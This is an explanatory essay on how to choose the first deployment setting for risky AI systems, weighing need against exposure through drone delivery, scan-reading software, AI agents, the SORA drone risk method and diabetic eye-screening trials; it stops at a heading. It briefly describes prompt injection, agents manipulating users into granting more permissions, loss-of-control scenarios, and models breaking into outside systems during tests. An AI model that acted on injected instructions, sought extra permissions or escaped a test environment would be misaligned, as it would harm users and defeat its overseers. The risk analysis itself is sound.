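# Choosing Where Risky AI Is Deployed First: Weighing Benefit Against Exposure

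## What a first deployment setting is and who chooses it

The first deployment setting of an AI system is the place, population, task and permissions with which it first handles cases that have real consequences. Simulations and laboratory tests come before it, and wide use may follow. The choice matters most for systems that could do serious harm, such as self-driving cars, programs that read medical scans, drones that fly out of their operator's sight, and general-purpose language models. Whoever chooses the setting also determines, knowingly or not, who benefits early and who is exposed to harm if the system fails.

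A drone carrying blood to a rural hospital and one carrying lunch to a suburb may have much the same hardware and software. According to *For Drone Deliveries in Flight, Local Policy in the US* (Kaye, 2026), Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has tested urgent blood deliveries in the UK and delivers groceries and hot sandwiches in Texas and the American Southeast. Zipline, which started with blood for hospitals in Rwanda, now flies for Walmart.

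Need means how badly off people in a setting are without the system, regardless of what they can pay. A bleeding patient in a hospital that has run out of the right blood has very little to fall back on, while the suburban customer can cook at home. Exposure is the amount of harm the system could do in the setting. It depends on how many people the system can reach, how often and how badly it can fail, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Exposure is higher on a suburban route, which crosses gardens perhaps dozens of times a day, than on a rural one, which mostly crosses fields. Operators also learn different things from the two routes. On November 20, 2026, an Amazon drone caught on utility lines in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and crashed into a residential garage. Its operator would have learned very little about that kind of accident from years of clean flights over farmland.

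### The four parts of a setting

Changing any one of the four parts can change the risk, even if the machine stays the same. Place is the obvious example. If the blood drone's route moves from fields to a town center, a falling drone is far more likely to hit someone.

Population covers both the people who use the system and bystanders, who never chose to use it but could be harmed by it. A drone crossing a factory yard on a weekday flies over adults who have had a safety briefing, but if the factory holds a family day there, the drone flies over children who haven't had one.

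How much harm a failure does depends on the task. A drone that fails to deliver lunch annoys a customer, but a patient may die when a unit of blood doesn't arrive, even if the drone comes down harmlessly in a field. Fewer bystanders are at risk at the rural hospital, but it is not the safer setting in every respect because the patient waiting for the delivery has more to lose.

Permissions cover what the system may do, how far and how often it may do it, and who supervises it. A program that drafts scan reports for a radiologist to correct poses a different risk from the same program sending its reports straight to patients. In American drone delivery, the central permission is flight beyond the operator's line of sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still grants it by waiver, company by company, though it proposed a general rule in 2025. A lawyer whom Kaye interviewed expects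 the final version to expand such flights significantly. Range also matters. TechSpot's *Amazon's delivery drones are annoying an entire Texas neighborhood* (2026) reports a 7.5-mile service area for the drones from one distribution center. If that figure is a radius, they may fly over about 177 square miles. Halving the radius would reduce the area to about 44 square miles without any change to the aircraft.

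A developer who reports that a system "worked in Texas" has therefore named one part out of four.

### Four kinds of candidate

The places that developers and officials consider for a first deployment tend to be of four kinds, though real ones overlap.

The rural hospital is a high-need niche, a small setting where the alternatives are poor and a failure can reach few people. Even an imperfect system may do a lot of good there, because the comparator (what people would get if nobody deployed the AI) is so bad. But the same lack of good alternatives leaves people with little to fall back on when the system breaks, and makes it hard for them to refuse it.

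Delivering lunch by drone in the suburbs is an easy commercial market. Customers pay, the task is simple and permission is easy to get, though the need may be slight. Kaye mentions toothpaste and tennis balls among the cargo. Revenue can pay for the next version of the system, and a steady flow of orders builds experience. But easy permission doesn't mean that exposure is low. Rice (2026), in *Amazon drone delivery could soon come to more Texans*, reports that some people who live near an Amazon distribution center in North Texas are upset that their community was among the first to approve drone deliveries.

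A developer who wants to learn quickly may prefer a difficult setting, where unusual cases come up often. A self-driving car can encounter more cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans in a week in a crowded city center than in months in a quiet suburb. But the system then faces these cases when it is least ready for them, and the people in the street did not volunteer to be part of the test.

Another possible first setting is a closed site, such as a mine, where outsiders cannot enter and only trained staff work near the machine. The site's operator can brief everyone at risk and halt the work. But safety and performance shown there may not transfer to other settings. For example, a driverless truck with a spotless record in a mine has not been tested around children on bicycles.

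### Who decides, and what they want

No single party controls the choice. The developer usually acts first by deciding where to apply, and it wants revenue, experience and speed. Amazon said in October 2026 that it had 16 active drone sites in the United States and planned to offer drone service to 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. A company on that timetable has a strong reason to favor places where it can get approval quickly.

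A regulator responsible for safety may also have a mandate to allow the technology into use. According to the FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023), the agency alone regulates aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at every altitude, and Congress has repeatedly told it to bring drones into the national airspace.

A host institution is the hospital, mine or shop that provides the premises, staff or patients for a deployment. It wants a better service for its people, without disruption or lawsuits. Its views deserve more weight than they tend to get, because the host often knows best how well things work without the AI. A hospital's staff, for example, can tell a developer how long blood takes to arrive by road.

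The local community wants quiet, privacy, safety and some share of the benefit, but it has the least say in American drone delivery. Towns may regulate land use and decide where drones take off and land. They may not set flight paths or altitudes for safety reasons, and the FAA thinks federal law would very likely override a citywide flight ban. In 2017 a federal court ruled against Newton, Massachusetts, which had banned drone flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission and over public property without the city's. *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones* (Rowe, 2026) reports that residents of Richardson, Texas, object to constant noise, low flights and the lack of any regulator stepping in.

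Portland, Oregon, was more successful because it acted sooner. Its councilors put an item on their October 14 agenda authorizing the city to consider a moratorium on commercial drone facilities. Amazon suspended its plans for a launch site there, and the item passed unanimously.

### Why the first choice weighs more than later ones

Portland was dealing with a launch site that did not yet exist, while drones already fly over Richardson's residents. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general problem in 1980, and it is now called the control dilemma. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about or foresee them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know what to change. By the time they know, other technologies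 depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this to AI.

In the first deployment setting, people start to learn what a technology does and start to lose the freedom to change it. Winner wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, in the same year as Collingridge, that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technique, because choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites that passage to explain why it studies the early US hearings on AI oversight.

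Nuclear power is the best-documented case of a first setting shaping a technology's later use. Most power reactors use ordinary "light" water, a design that Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes as widely considered inferior to the alternatives. It became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. When a civilian market appeared, light water was far ahead, and by the time rival designs were ready it was entrenched, even though power stations and submarines have different requirements.

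Utilities then made matters worse by ordering more reactors before they knew what the first ones cost. Suppliers sold the early commercial plants on turnkey contracts, delivering a finished plant at an agreed price, and lost heavily on them. The low prices misled utilities about what a reactor cost. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) found that real construction and operating costs for the earliest plants became known only after utilities had ordered most of the plants that now exist. Generative AI has followed a similar course, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), with many risks coming to light only after wide deployment.

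Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to detect and fix. Croy objects that monitoring and easy correction cost money, and a developer has to decide how much of them to pay for. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a program to monitor air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution. If ignorance were total, there would be no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. But Croy argues that ignorance comes in degrees, since the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. That seems right, and it applies to the choice of a first setting, where the developer normally knows some of the dangers well. For example, the damage a falling drone would do to a roof is easy to work out, while how a neighborhood will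 feel after six months of the noise is much harder to predict.

The historical evidence also counts against the bleakest version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that societies have managed many new technologies rather well. They did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. They also did well when a small number of competent organizations could build in layers of precaution, as in civil aviation. The article argues that nuclear power is another example; its one large commercial accident in the United States has a projected death toll of zero. The Navy's early choice may have left the world with a second-best reactor, but American regulators were still able to control it.

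The same article lists artificial intelligence among the hard cases, which are loosely defined technologies with so many uses that the risks depend on what people do with them, and rules can easily fail to cover the risks they were written for. A narrow first setting can reduce that difficulty. If a program only drafts scan reports in one hospital for one radiologist to check, the staff can list the few ways it might fail before it starts, whereas "AI in medicine" is too broad to have a particular way of failing.

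### New technology as a social experiment

If nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology, its first use in society is an experiment. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, develops this idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a known design is not. To address the control dilemma, he proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting, rather than relying on prediction alone. A first deployment setting is the opening stage of this process.

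Medicine has had rules for experiments on people since the Nuremberg Code of the 1940s. Van de Poel went through that code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule article by article, grouped their requirements under the four standard principles of medical ethics, and rewrote them as 16 conditions for technology.

| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Harm | 1. No other reasonable way of learning about the risks and benefits remains. 2. Someone monitors data and risks, with care for privacy. 3. Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop. 4. They contain risks as far as is reasonable. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. 6. The set-up stays flexible and avoids locking society in. 7. The experiment does not weaken society's capacity to absorb surprises. |
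| Benefit | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. Everyone knows who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment. |
| Autonomy | 10. The people subject to the experiment have information about it. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. 12. Its subjects can influence how it starts, runs, changes and ends. 13. They can withdraw. |
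| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or gain particularly from it. 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. 16. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, brings compensation. |

Individual informed consent, which is central to medical ethics, is deliberately left out of the table. Nobody can find and ask every person a new technology might affect. Even if somebody could, requiring consent from everyone would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. The facts a sensible person would want before agreeing also may not exist yet. Collective approval (condition 11) replaces individual consent, and conditions 12 to 16 protect minorities because a majority may vote to put the burden on a few people. Condition 8 is modest because van de Poel doubts that anyone knows enough about an experimental technology to calculate a ratio of benefit to risk.

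The Texas drones show why approval alone is not enough. A community there approved the flights, which partly meets condition 11. But a neighbor who dislikes them can withdraw only by moving house, and residents who complain that no regulator will step in are describing a failure of conditions 9 and 12.

Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that hold unless a weightier moral reason overrides them, and he warns against using them as a checklist. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a blog essay on the framework, asks whether some of the conditions are essential or whether society can drop any of them in the name of progress. This question has at least a partial answer. It seems very hard to justify giving up the ability to stop, to contain the damage and to reverse it (conditions 3, 4 and 16), because without those abilities the lessons of the experiment come too late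 to help. The essay also doubts that digital products, which have long gone wherever the market took them, will ever be governed this way. That doubt is about politics, and it may well be correct.

### Uses that should have no first setting

For some uses, no setting meets those conditions. Choosing a setting carefully helps by keeping early failures small enough to learn from, which isn't possible for a system whose first failure could be a nuclear launch. A trial without failures wouldn't prove much either. When biologists began to recombine DNA in the 1970s, they paused the work, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* grants that this may have been good management but says it may also have been luck, and we can't tell which from the outcome.

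For uses like these the right decision is a ban. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the global governance of AI, notes that bans have historically been comparatively effective and that a ban on military AI in nuclear command and control is gaining support. It also raises the difficulty of specifying the harm a ban should prevent. The parts of a setting help somewhat here, because a workable ban has to name two of them, the task and the permission. "AI in nuclear command" could loosely cover software that schedules maintenance at a missile base, software that officers use to determine whether an attack is under way, and software that can order a launch. A ban that doesn't specify which of these it covers will either block the maintenance software or fail to cover the warning system.

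## Estimating how much harm a setting exposes people to

Before anyone deploys a system, its developer can put a rough number on the exposure in a setting:

expected harm = encounters × chance of failure × severity × (1 − share of failures caught or reversed)

An encounter is any occasion on which the system could hurt someone, such as one scan or one hour of flight. Suppose a program reads 20,000 chest scans a year at a city hospital and misses something serious in 1 percent of them, or 200 scans. If a radiologist then reads every scan and catches 95 percent of the misses, ten patients a year go home with a disease that nobody spotted.

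The number of encounters depends largely on the place and population, severity depends on the task, and the share of failures caught depends on permissions. The chance of failure depends on the setting as well as the software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems can perform worse in new contexts, such as programs that misclassify images when the lighting changes. A program that did well on a teaching hospital's new scanner may do worse on a twenty-year-old machine in a remote clinic.

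The share caught is the easiest of these numbers to overestimate. People tend to trust confident-sounding output, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a radiologist who has agreed with the program 500 times in a row may start checking less carefully. If the radiologist catches 80 percent of the misses instead of 95, the number of patients who go home undiagnosed rises from 10 to 40, even though the software hasn't changed.

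### What the average leaves out

Two settings can have the same expected harm even if one has a single death every year, which gives the developer a chance to repair the fault early, and the other has none for a century and then a hundred in an afternoon. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a "playbook" on loss of control from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, rank scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Their mildest category holds events that people can contain fairly easily, and their worst is human extinction. A developer choosing a first setting can use the same two measures by recording, alongside the expected harm, the worst single event that could plausibly happen there and how long it would take to stop.

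Averages also mislead when failures happen together. Fifty radiologists make their mistakes at different times, but a faulty update can make fifty copies of one program fail on the same morning, leaving no hospital with staff to lend its neighbor. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, could fail together in this way if they share a base model or tools. They add that there is still little evidence of this from deployed systems.

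Estimates of the chance of failure usually come from past cases and assume that future ones will resemble them. An attacker can break that assumption by choosing the input that makes the system fail and the moment when failure does the most harm. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. An agent that fails once in a million ordinary tasks might fail every time on a page an attacker has written for it. Exposure therefore depends partly on how many strangers can put text or images in front of the system, which gives a closed site an advantage.

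A single total also mixes bystanders with people who chose the risk. Drone regulators set safety targets only for people who have no part in the flight, and expect those involved to accept the risk by informed consent.

### A worked method: the risk assessment for drones

Those targets belong to the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the most developed method for comparing settings of this kind. It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, and covers the wide range of drone operations between hobby flights and carrying passengers. JARUS released the current version, 2.5, in May 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in September 2025, and it is in the June 2026 edition of the EU rules, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules* (2026).

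JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target for drones of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS chose these rates so that drones would pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aircraft do. In its adaptation of SORA, *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* (the edition that applied until October 2026), the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) said it was working with JARUS to check the assumptions behind the rates and update the accident data.

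The method has ten steps, but its core is three lookups, so an operator does not have to calculate a death rate. The figures that follow come from EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

The operator starts with the ground risk class, which depends on the aircraft's size and top speed and on how many people live below. For a drone up to three meters across with a top speed of up to 35 meters per second, the class is 1 over ground that outsiders cannot enter. Elsewhere, it is 3 where there are fewer than 5 people per square kilometer, and it rises by one each time that limit increases tenfold, reaching 7 for densities below 50,000. A larger or faster aircraft generally has a higher class because it endangers a bigger area if it crashes. The operator has to use the most crowded part of the route and the margin around it, so one village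 can set the class for a flight that is mostly over fields.

The operator may then subtract points for precautions. They can take off one point if the drone could not break through a roof and most people below are indoors. They can also take off one or two points for equipment that softens the impact, such as a parachute, depending on how strong the evidence is that the equipment works.

The air risk class, which comes next, runs from a to d and describes how often the drone would meet a crewed aircraft. It depends on altitude, whether the airspace is controlled, how near the airports are, and whether the land below is urban or rural. In class a, crewed aircraft are so rare that the drone needs no system for avoiding them. EASA gives parts of northern Sweden as an example. The likelihood of an encounter is low in class b, moderate in c and high in d. An operator can lower the class, for example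 by flying only at certain hours.

A final table combines the two classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI, which determines how much proof the operator must supply. In this example, a delivery drone 2.5 meters across with a top speed of 30 meters per second flies without any precautions. The rural flight crosses small farms in class B airspace, and the urban flight crosses a downtown.

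| | Rural flight | Urban flight |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer | Under 50 | Under 50,000 |
| Ground risk class | 4 | 7 |
| Air risk class | b | Any, since the level comes out the same |
| Assurance level (SAIL) | III | VI |
| Proof that the design is safe | The designer's statement, if the national authority accepts it | A type certificate from EASA |
| Safety objectives that need the strictest proof | 1 of 17 | 17 of 17 |

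*AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* gives an assumed rate of losing control for each level. At level II the rate is less than once in 100 flight hours, and each further level divides it by ten. The rural drone can therefore lose control up to once in 1,000 hours. To meet the target of at most one death per million hours, no more than one in 1,000 of those failures may kill somebody, which is plausible over farmland. Downtown the density limit is a thousand times higher, so a falling drone is roughly a thousand times likelier to hit someone. The calculation therefore treats practically every failure there as a death, and the drone must lose control less than once in a million hours to meet the target. Expected harm is the same for both flights, but the downtown drone has to be much more reliable, which is harder to prove.

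As the required failure rate falls, it soon becomes impossible to prove by test flights that a drone meets it. For level III, EASA lets an operator support its procedures with about 3,000 hours of test flights. Flying 3,000 hours without a loss of control gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one per 1,000 flight hours. Reaching the same confidence for one per million hours would take three million hours, or more than 340 years for one drone flying day and night. EASA stops accepting this kind of evidence above level IV.

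Small changes to the setting can change these results a lot. If rescue helicopters often use the rural valley, the air class might rise to c and the level to IV, where EASA has to verify the design itself. In class d airspace, the same farmland flight would need level VI, as much proof as the flight over downtown. A parachute and the credit for people indoors could each lower the urban ground class by one point, bringing it to 5 and the level to IV outside class d airspace. A suburb of single-family houses on small lots, like the ones where American companies deliver lunch, would normally be in ground class 6 and need at least level V, and EASA would require a type certificate there as well.

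SORA is precise partly because it covers so little. It deals only with crashes that kill outsiders on the ground or in other aircraft. It doesn't cover noise or privacy, and damage to critical infrastructure, such as a drone hitting utility lines, needs a separate assessment. It also wouldn't count a patient who died because a blood delivery never arrived. EASA's text allows national authorities to consider other kinds of harm and warns against using the method as a checklist. SORA is still a good model in one respect, because it requires more proof as exposure rises, whereas developers who are free to choose tend to offer whatever proof they already have.

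### Criticality, access and permissions for AI agents

The people an AI agent can harm may live far from it, so nobody has an equivalent of the population map for agents. Bengio and colleagues instead describe an agent's surroundings by three features. Criticality is the importance of the systems the agent works with, which is high for power grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. Access covers the channels through which the agent can affect the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to use other software. Permissions are what the agent is allowed to do, such as run code, open accounts or move money.

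Stix and colleagues use three very similar features: deployment context, affordances and permissions. They recommend listing every action that a given kind of access would make possible, including unwanted ones, and then cutting permissions to the minimum the task needs, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. They also want deployers to trace how a failure might spread to connected systems. Both groups developed these ideas for cases in which an AI system escapes human control altogether, but the features also apply to ordinary mistakes, which can be just as damaging, as when an agent misreads an invoice and empties a bank account.

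An agent that manages a rural clinic's drug supply might at first only read the stock list and draft an order, which a nurse checks and sends. A later version gets an internet connection and permission to pay suppliers from the clinic's account, so a forged web page could now cost the clinic its budget. If the health service then connects the agent to the system that allocates drugs across the region, a mistake could leave a dozen other clinics short of insulin, even though the first clinic still has the same patients.

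Criticality, access and permissions combine differently from drone risks. A drone can kill someone by falling on them or by colliding with an aircraft, so a low risk of one cannot make up for a high risk of the other, and the worst air class leads to the highest level even over empty fields. Serious harm from an AI agent tends to depend on all three features together. An agent that can read a power grid's controls but cannot change them or pass on what it reads is unlikely to cause a blackout. Sharply reducing one feature can therefore lower the risk more than slightly reducing all three, provided the reduction holds. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access or permissions, which is a reason not to let the people who work with the agent every day make those decisions.

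The agent framework lacks numbers. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely their scenarios are, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to set thresholds at which precautions should become mandatory. A developer can use these tools to rank two settings for the same agent, usually with some confidence, but not to show that either one meets a target like one death per million hours. Tight limits also reduce an agent's usefulness, and an agent that can do very little may not be worth deploying.

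### When a small setting is not a safe one

People often choose a small or remote setting on the assumption that little can go wrong there. This assumption is mostly sound for a drone over farmland, because few people are below, the aircraft can be made to come down within a known area, and any death would be noticed. If any of these conditions is missing, a small setting can expose people to more harm than a large one.

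Exposure depends on the share of failures that somebody catches as well as on the number of encounters, and in remote settings that share is often low. Suppose the program from the city hospital also reads 2,000 scans a year at a remote clinic that has no radiologist. At the same 1 percent failure rate, it misses 20 serious findings, and nobody catches any of them. The clinic has a tenth of the city hospital's scans but twice as many undiagnosed patients. The clinic's patients may still be better off than if nobody had read their scans, but that is a benefit and does not make the exposure low. The same problem arises wherever an agent works unwatched. Bengio and colleagues say that agents' failures can do more harm than those of software that only produces text for a person to review, partly because people lack chances to intervene.

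Errors that nobody catches also tend to go unrecorded. SORA works partly because deaths are easy to count, and EASA calls the risk of under-reporting them "almost non-existent." But a missed tumor may be discovered two years later at a different hospital, if at all. Suppose the clinic learns of only 2 of its 20 misses. Its records then show an error rate of 0.1 percent, while the city hospital, whose radiologist found 190 misses in 20,000 scans, records 0.95 percent. Judging by these records, the program would seem to work nearly ten times better at the clinic.

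The remedy is to look for errors instead of waiting for reports. A remote radiologist could re-read a random 200 of the clinic's scans and would expect to find two misses. The chance of finding none is still about one in eight, so a single sample with no misses should offer little reassurance.

Estimates of exposure also need to include people outside the setting whom the system could reach if it left. For drones, regulators require the operator to consider the population within three minutes' flight at top speed, with a minimum distance of 5 kilometers and a maximum of 35, in case the aircraft goes out of control and keeps flying. For the drone in the rural example, the distance is 5.4 kilometers. In EASA's worked example for such a drone at level III, basic containment is enough only if the surrounding area averages no more than 50,000 people per square kilometer and no outdoor crowd of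 more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometer of the flight zone. A quiet route past a large stadium may therefore be acceptable on most days but not on the day of a match.

Once an agent is online, deploying it far from a city does not limit whom it can harm. Even a test that its designers believe is sealed may not be, as Anthropic found in 2026 when its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents that interact in them. If one organization runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. If several organizations share a marketplace under agreed rules, each can stop only its own. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and other people increasingly hold the available controls.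 A clinic with one agent and three nurses is in this last group if the agent deals online with the agents of unknown suppliers.

Harm can spread beyond the setting where the software is used. A program that prescribes antibiotics too freely in one isolated valley may help breed resistant bacteria, which patients can then carry to a city. A setting that looks small may also be one of many. If 500 clinics each use the same program to read 2,000 scans a year, the program reads a million scans a year in total, and a fault in it affects all 500 clinics at once. A developer who assesses each clinic separately will miss how large the combined exposure is.

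Anyone estimating exposure should have written answers to these questions before comparing one setting with another:

- How many encounters will there be in a year, and how many of the people at risk are bystanders?
- Where does the failure rate come from, and how closely did those conditions resemble this setting?
- What is the worst single event that could plausibly happen, and how long would it take to stop?
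- Who would notice an error, how soon, and what could they still do about it?
- Who is looking for errors that nobody reports?
- Which other sites run the same software, and could they all fail at once?
- Which strangers can put material in front of the system?
- By what routes could the system, or the effects of its mistakes, leave the setting?

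## Estimating benefit against what people would otherwise have

An AI program that reads scans at a remote clinic may leave patients better off even if it misses 20 serious findings a year. That depends on who would otherwise read the scans. Suppose 60 scans a year show something serious and the program finds 40 of them. If nobody else would read the scans, 40 more people a year get a diagnosis. If a nurse at the clinic already spots 25, the gain falls to 15. If a radiologist in the city could read the scans over the internet and find 55, using the program instead means 15 fewer people get a diagnosis.

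The estimate of benefit therefore needs two outcomes:

expected benefit = people served × (average outcome with the AI − average outcome under the comparator)

The outcome should be something patients care about, such as keeping their sight. Studies often measure an earlier step instead, such as whether a photograph was read correctly, because that is quicker and cheaper to count.

A medical AI system tends to look bad when compared with the best care in the world, and it looks good when compared with no care. Comparison with the best care is useful for judging accuracy because it shows how much disease the system misses. But it is too strict a test for deciding whether to deploy the system in a poor setting, where the nurse who currently provides care would also fail it. Comparison with no care is appropriate only where people actually receive none, and someone has to verify that this is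 the case.

Usual local care is normally the best comparator to start with, but a clinic may not know how good its care is. Somebody has to pay a radiologist to re-read old scans to learn that the nurse spots 25 findings out of 60. The comparator can also change. If the health service plans to connect the clinic to the city's radiologists next spring, the program's benefit over five years is much smaller than its benefit this winter suggests.

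### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Early treatment often prevents vision loss, but the early stages usually have no symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye exams, which many patients never get. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites yearly exam rates of 50 to 60 percent among people with diabetes on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and 30 to 40 percent in smaller health systems and poor urban populations.

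In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first medical AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether they show more than mild disease.

The trial behind that decision, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Staff at the sites ran the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, and a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded these pictures. Of the 819 patients with full results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software found 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical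 adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of patients with more than mild disease that it flagged) was 87.2 percent, and its specificity (the share of other patients that it cleared) was 90.7 percent.

The Wisconsin center's standard is close to the best care anywhere, so the software faced a hard test. Ophthalmologists do not do especially well against that standard either. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which the doctors' average sensitivity was 33, 34 and 73 percent. The software misses about one ill patient in eight, which looks poor compared with the reading center but good compared with an ordinary eye exam. However, the trial measured only accuracy, and a correct diagnosis can save a patient's sight only if treatment follows.

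Later trials looked at whether patients complete an exam and go on to see a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted talk about why the exam matters. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22 percent) in the referral group within six months.

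Wolf and colleagues also report that 64 percent of the AI group "followed through" with a specialist, against 22 percent of the referral group. These percentages have different denominators, since the 64 percent is 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result and the 22 percent is the same 18 of 82 as before. Similar numbers of people saw a specialist in the two groups, but those in the AI group had an abnormal result as a reason to go, and none of the 18 in the referral group turned out to have the disease. Many of the AI's abnormal results were false alarms, though. Based on a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the AI had an estimated sensitivity of 100 percent and specificity of 78.9 percent, which implies that about 15 of the 25 patients did not have the disease.

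The estimated benefit also depends on the comparator. Wolf and colleagues considered comparing the AI with remote grading, in which a person elsewhere reads photographs taken at the clinic, but chose referral because it is the standard of care. Patients already in front of a camera will nearly always complete the exam, whoever reads the photographs, so much of the 78-point difference probably comes from having a camera at the clinic.

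A trial in Rwanda came closer to isolating what the software adds, because everyone in it had photographs taken. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that researchers screened 827 people and randomized the 275 who needed a referral. Among those who got the AI's result immediately, 51.5 percent went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6 percent of those who waited for a human grader's result. The gain over human grading was about 12 percentage points, and nearly half of the patients with an immediate result still did not go.

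The Rwandan figures include everyone the AI flagged, even if they were healthy. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a larger trial with a better measure. The trial was designed to randomize 2,364 people to either an immediate AI result or a phone call two to four weeks later. It would count only patients who truly had disease that needed a referral, so false alarms could not inflate the AI's score.

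*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins clinics in the United States and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care. The study was not randomized, but it covers the adults for whom the FDA authorized the system, whereas Wolf and colleagues' patients were too young. None of these studies measured sight, but there is good evidence that early detection and treatment prevent blindness, so for this disease, whether ill patients reach a specialist is a reasonable proxy for better health.

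### Need is not the same as willingness to pay

Few American patients with diabetes get an AI exam for diabetic retinopathy. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that, in the records of 62 US healthcare organizations, only 0.09 percent of patients with diabetes had one between 2021 and 2023. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. Glance's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* still used those figures in December 2025. Supply does not seem to be the obstacle. Three such systems now have FDA clearance (Retinal Physician, *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*), and the maker of IDx-DR says it is in more than 1,000 clinics (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*).

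Money is a likelier explanation for low uptake than patients not needing the exam. The average US payment per exam was $40.28 in 2023, and according to the review that Glance summarizes, this rate and the cost of cameras and software integration discourage clinics. If a camera and its installation cost $15,000, a clinic would need about 372 exams to earn that back, even if the exams cost nothing to perform. A practice with 2,000 diabetic patients, each examined once a year, would recover the money in about ten weeks. A rural clinic with 100 would take almost four years, although its patients may live much farther from an eye doctor.

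Patients' willingness to pay is no better a measure of need. Espinoza, whose Southern California clinics serve mostly minority patients, told KFF Health News, "They don't eat if they don't work." For these patients, a separate trip to an eye specialist can cost a day's wages. An exam at the clinic they already visit is worth a great deal to them, but they can pay very little for it, so a market survey would rank them near the bottom. In American clinics that use the AI exam, it seems to reach people whom eye care often misses. Hutton reports that almost half of the patients who had it were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of eye imaging.

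A developer can avoid confusing need with payment by first estimating the health gain, for example as cases of blindness prevented per 1,000 patients, and only then asking who would pay. Revenue still affects how long the benefit will last, because a clinic that cannot cover its costs will switch the system off, but it should not change the estimate of how large the benefit is.

### Fewer errors or better health: the Penda Health trials

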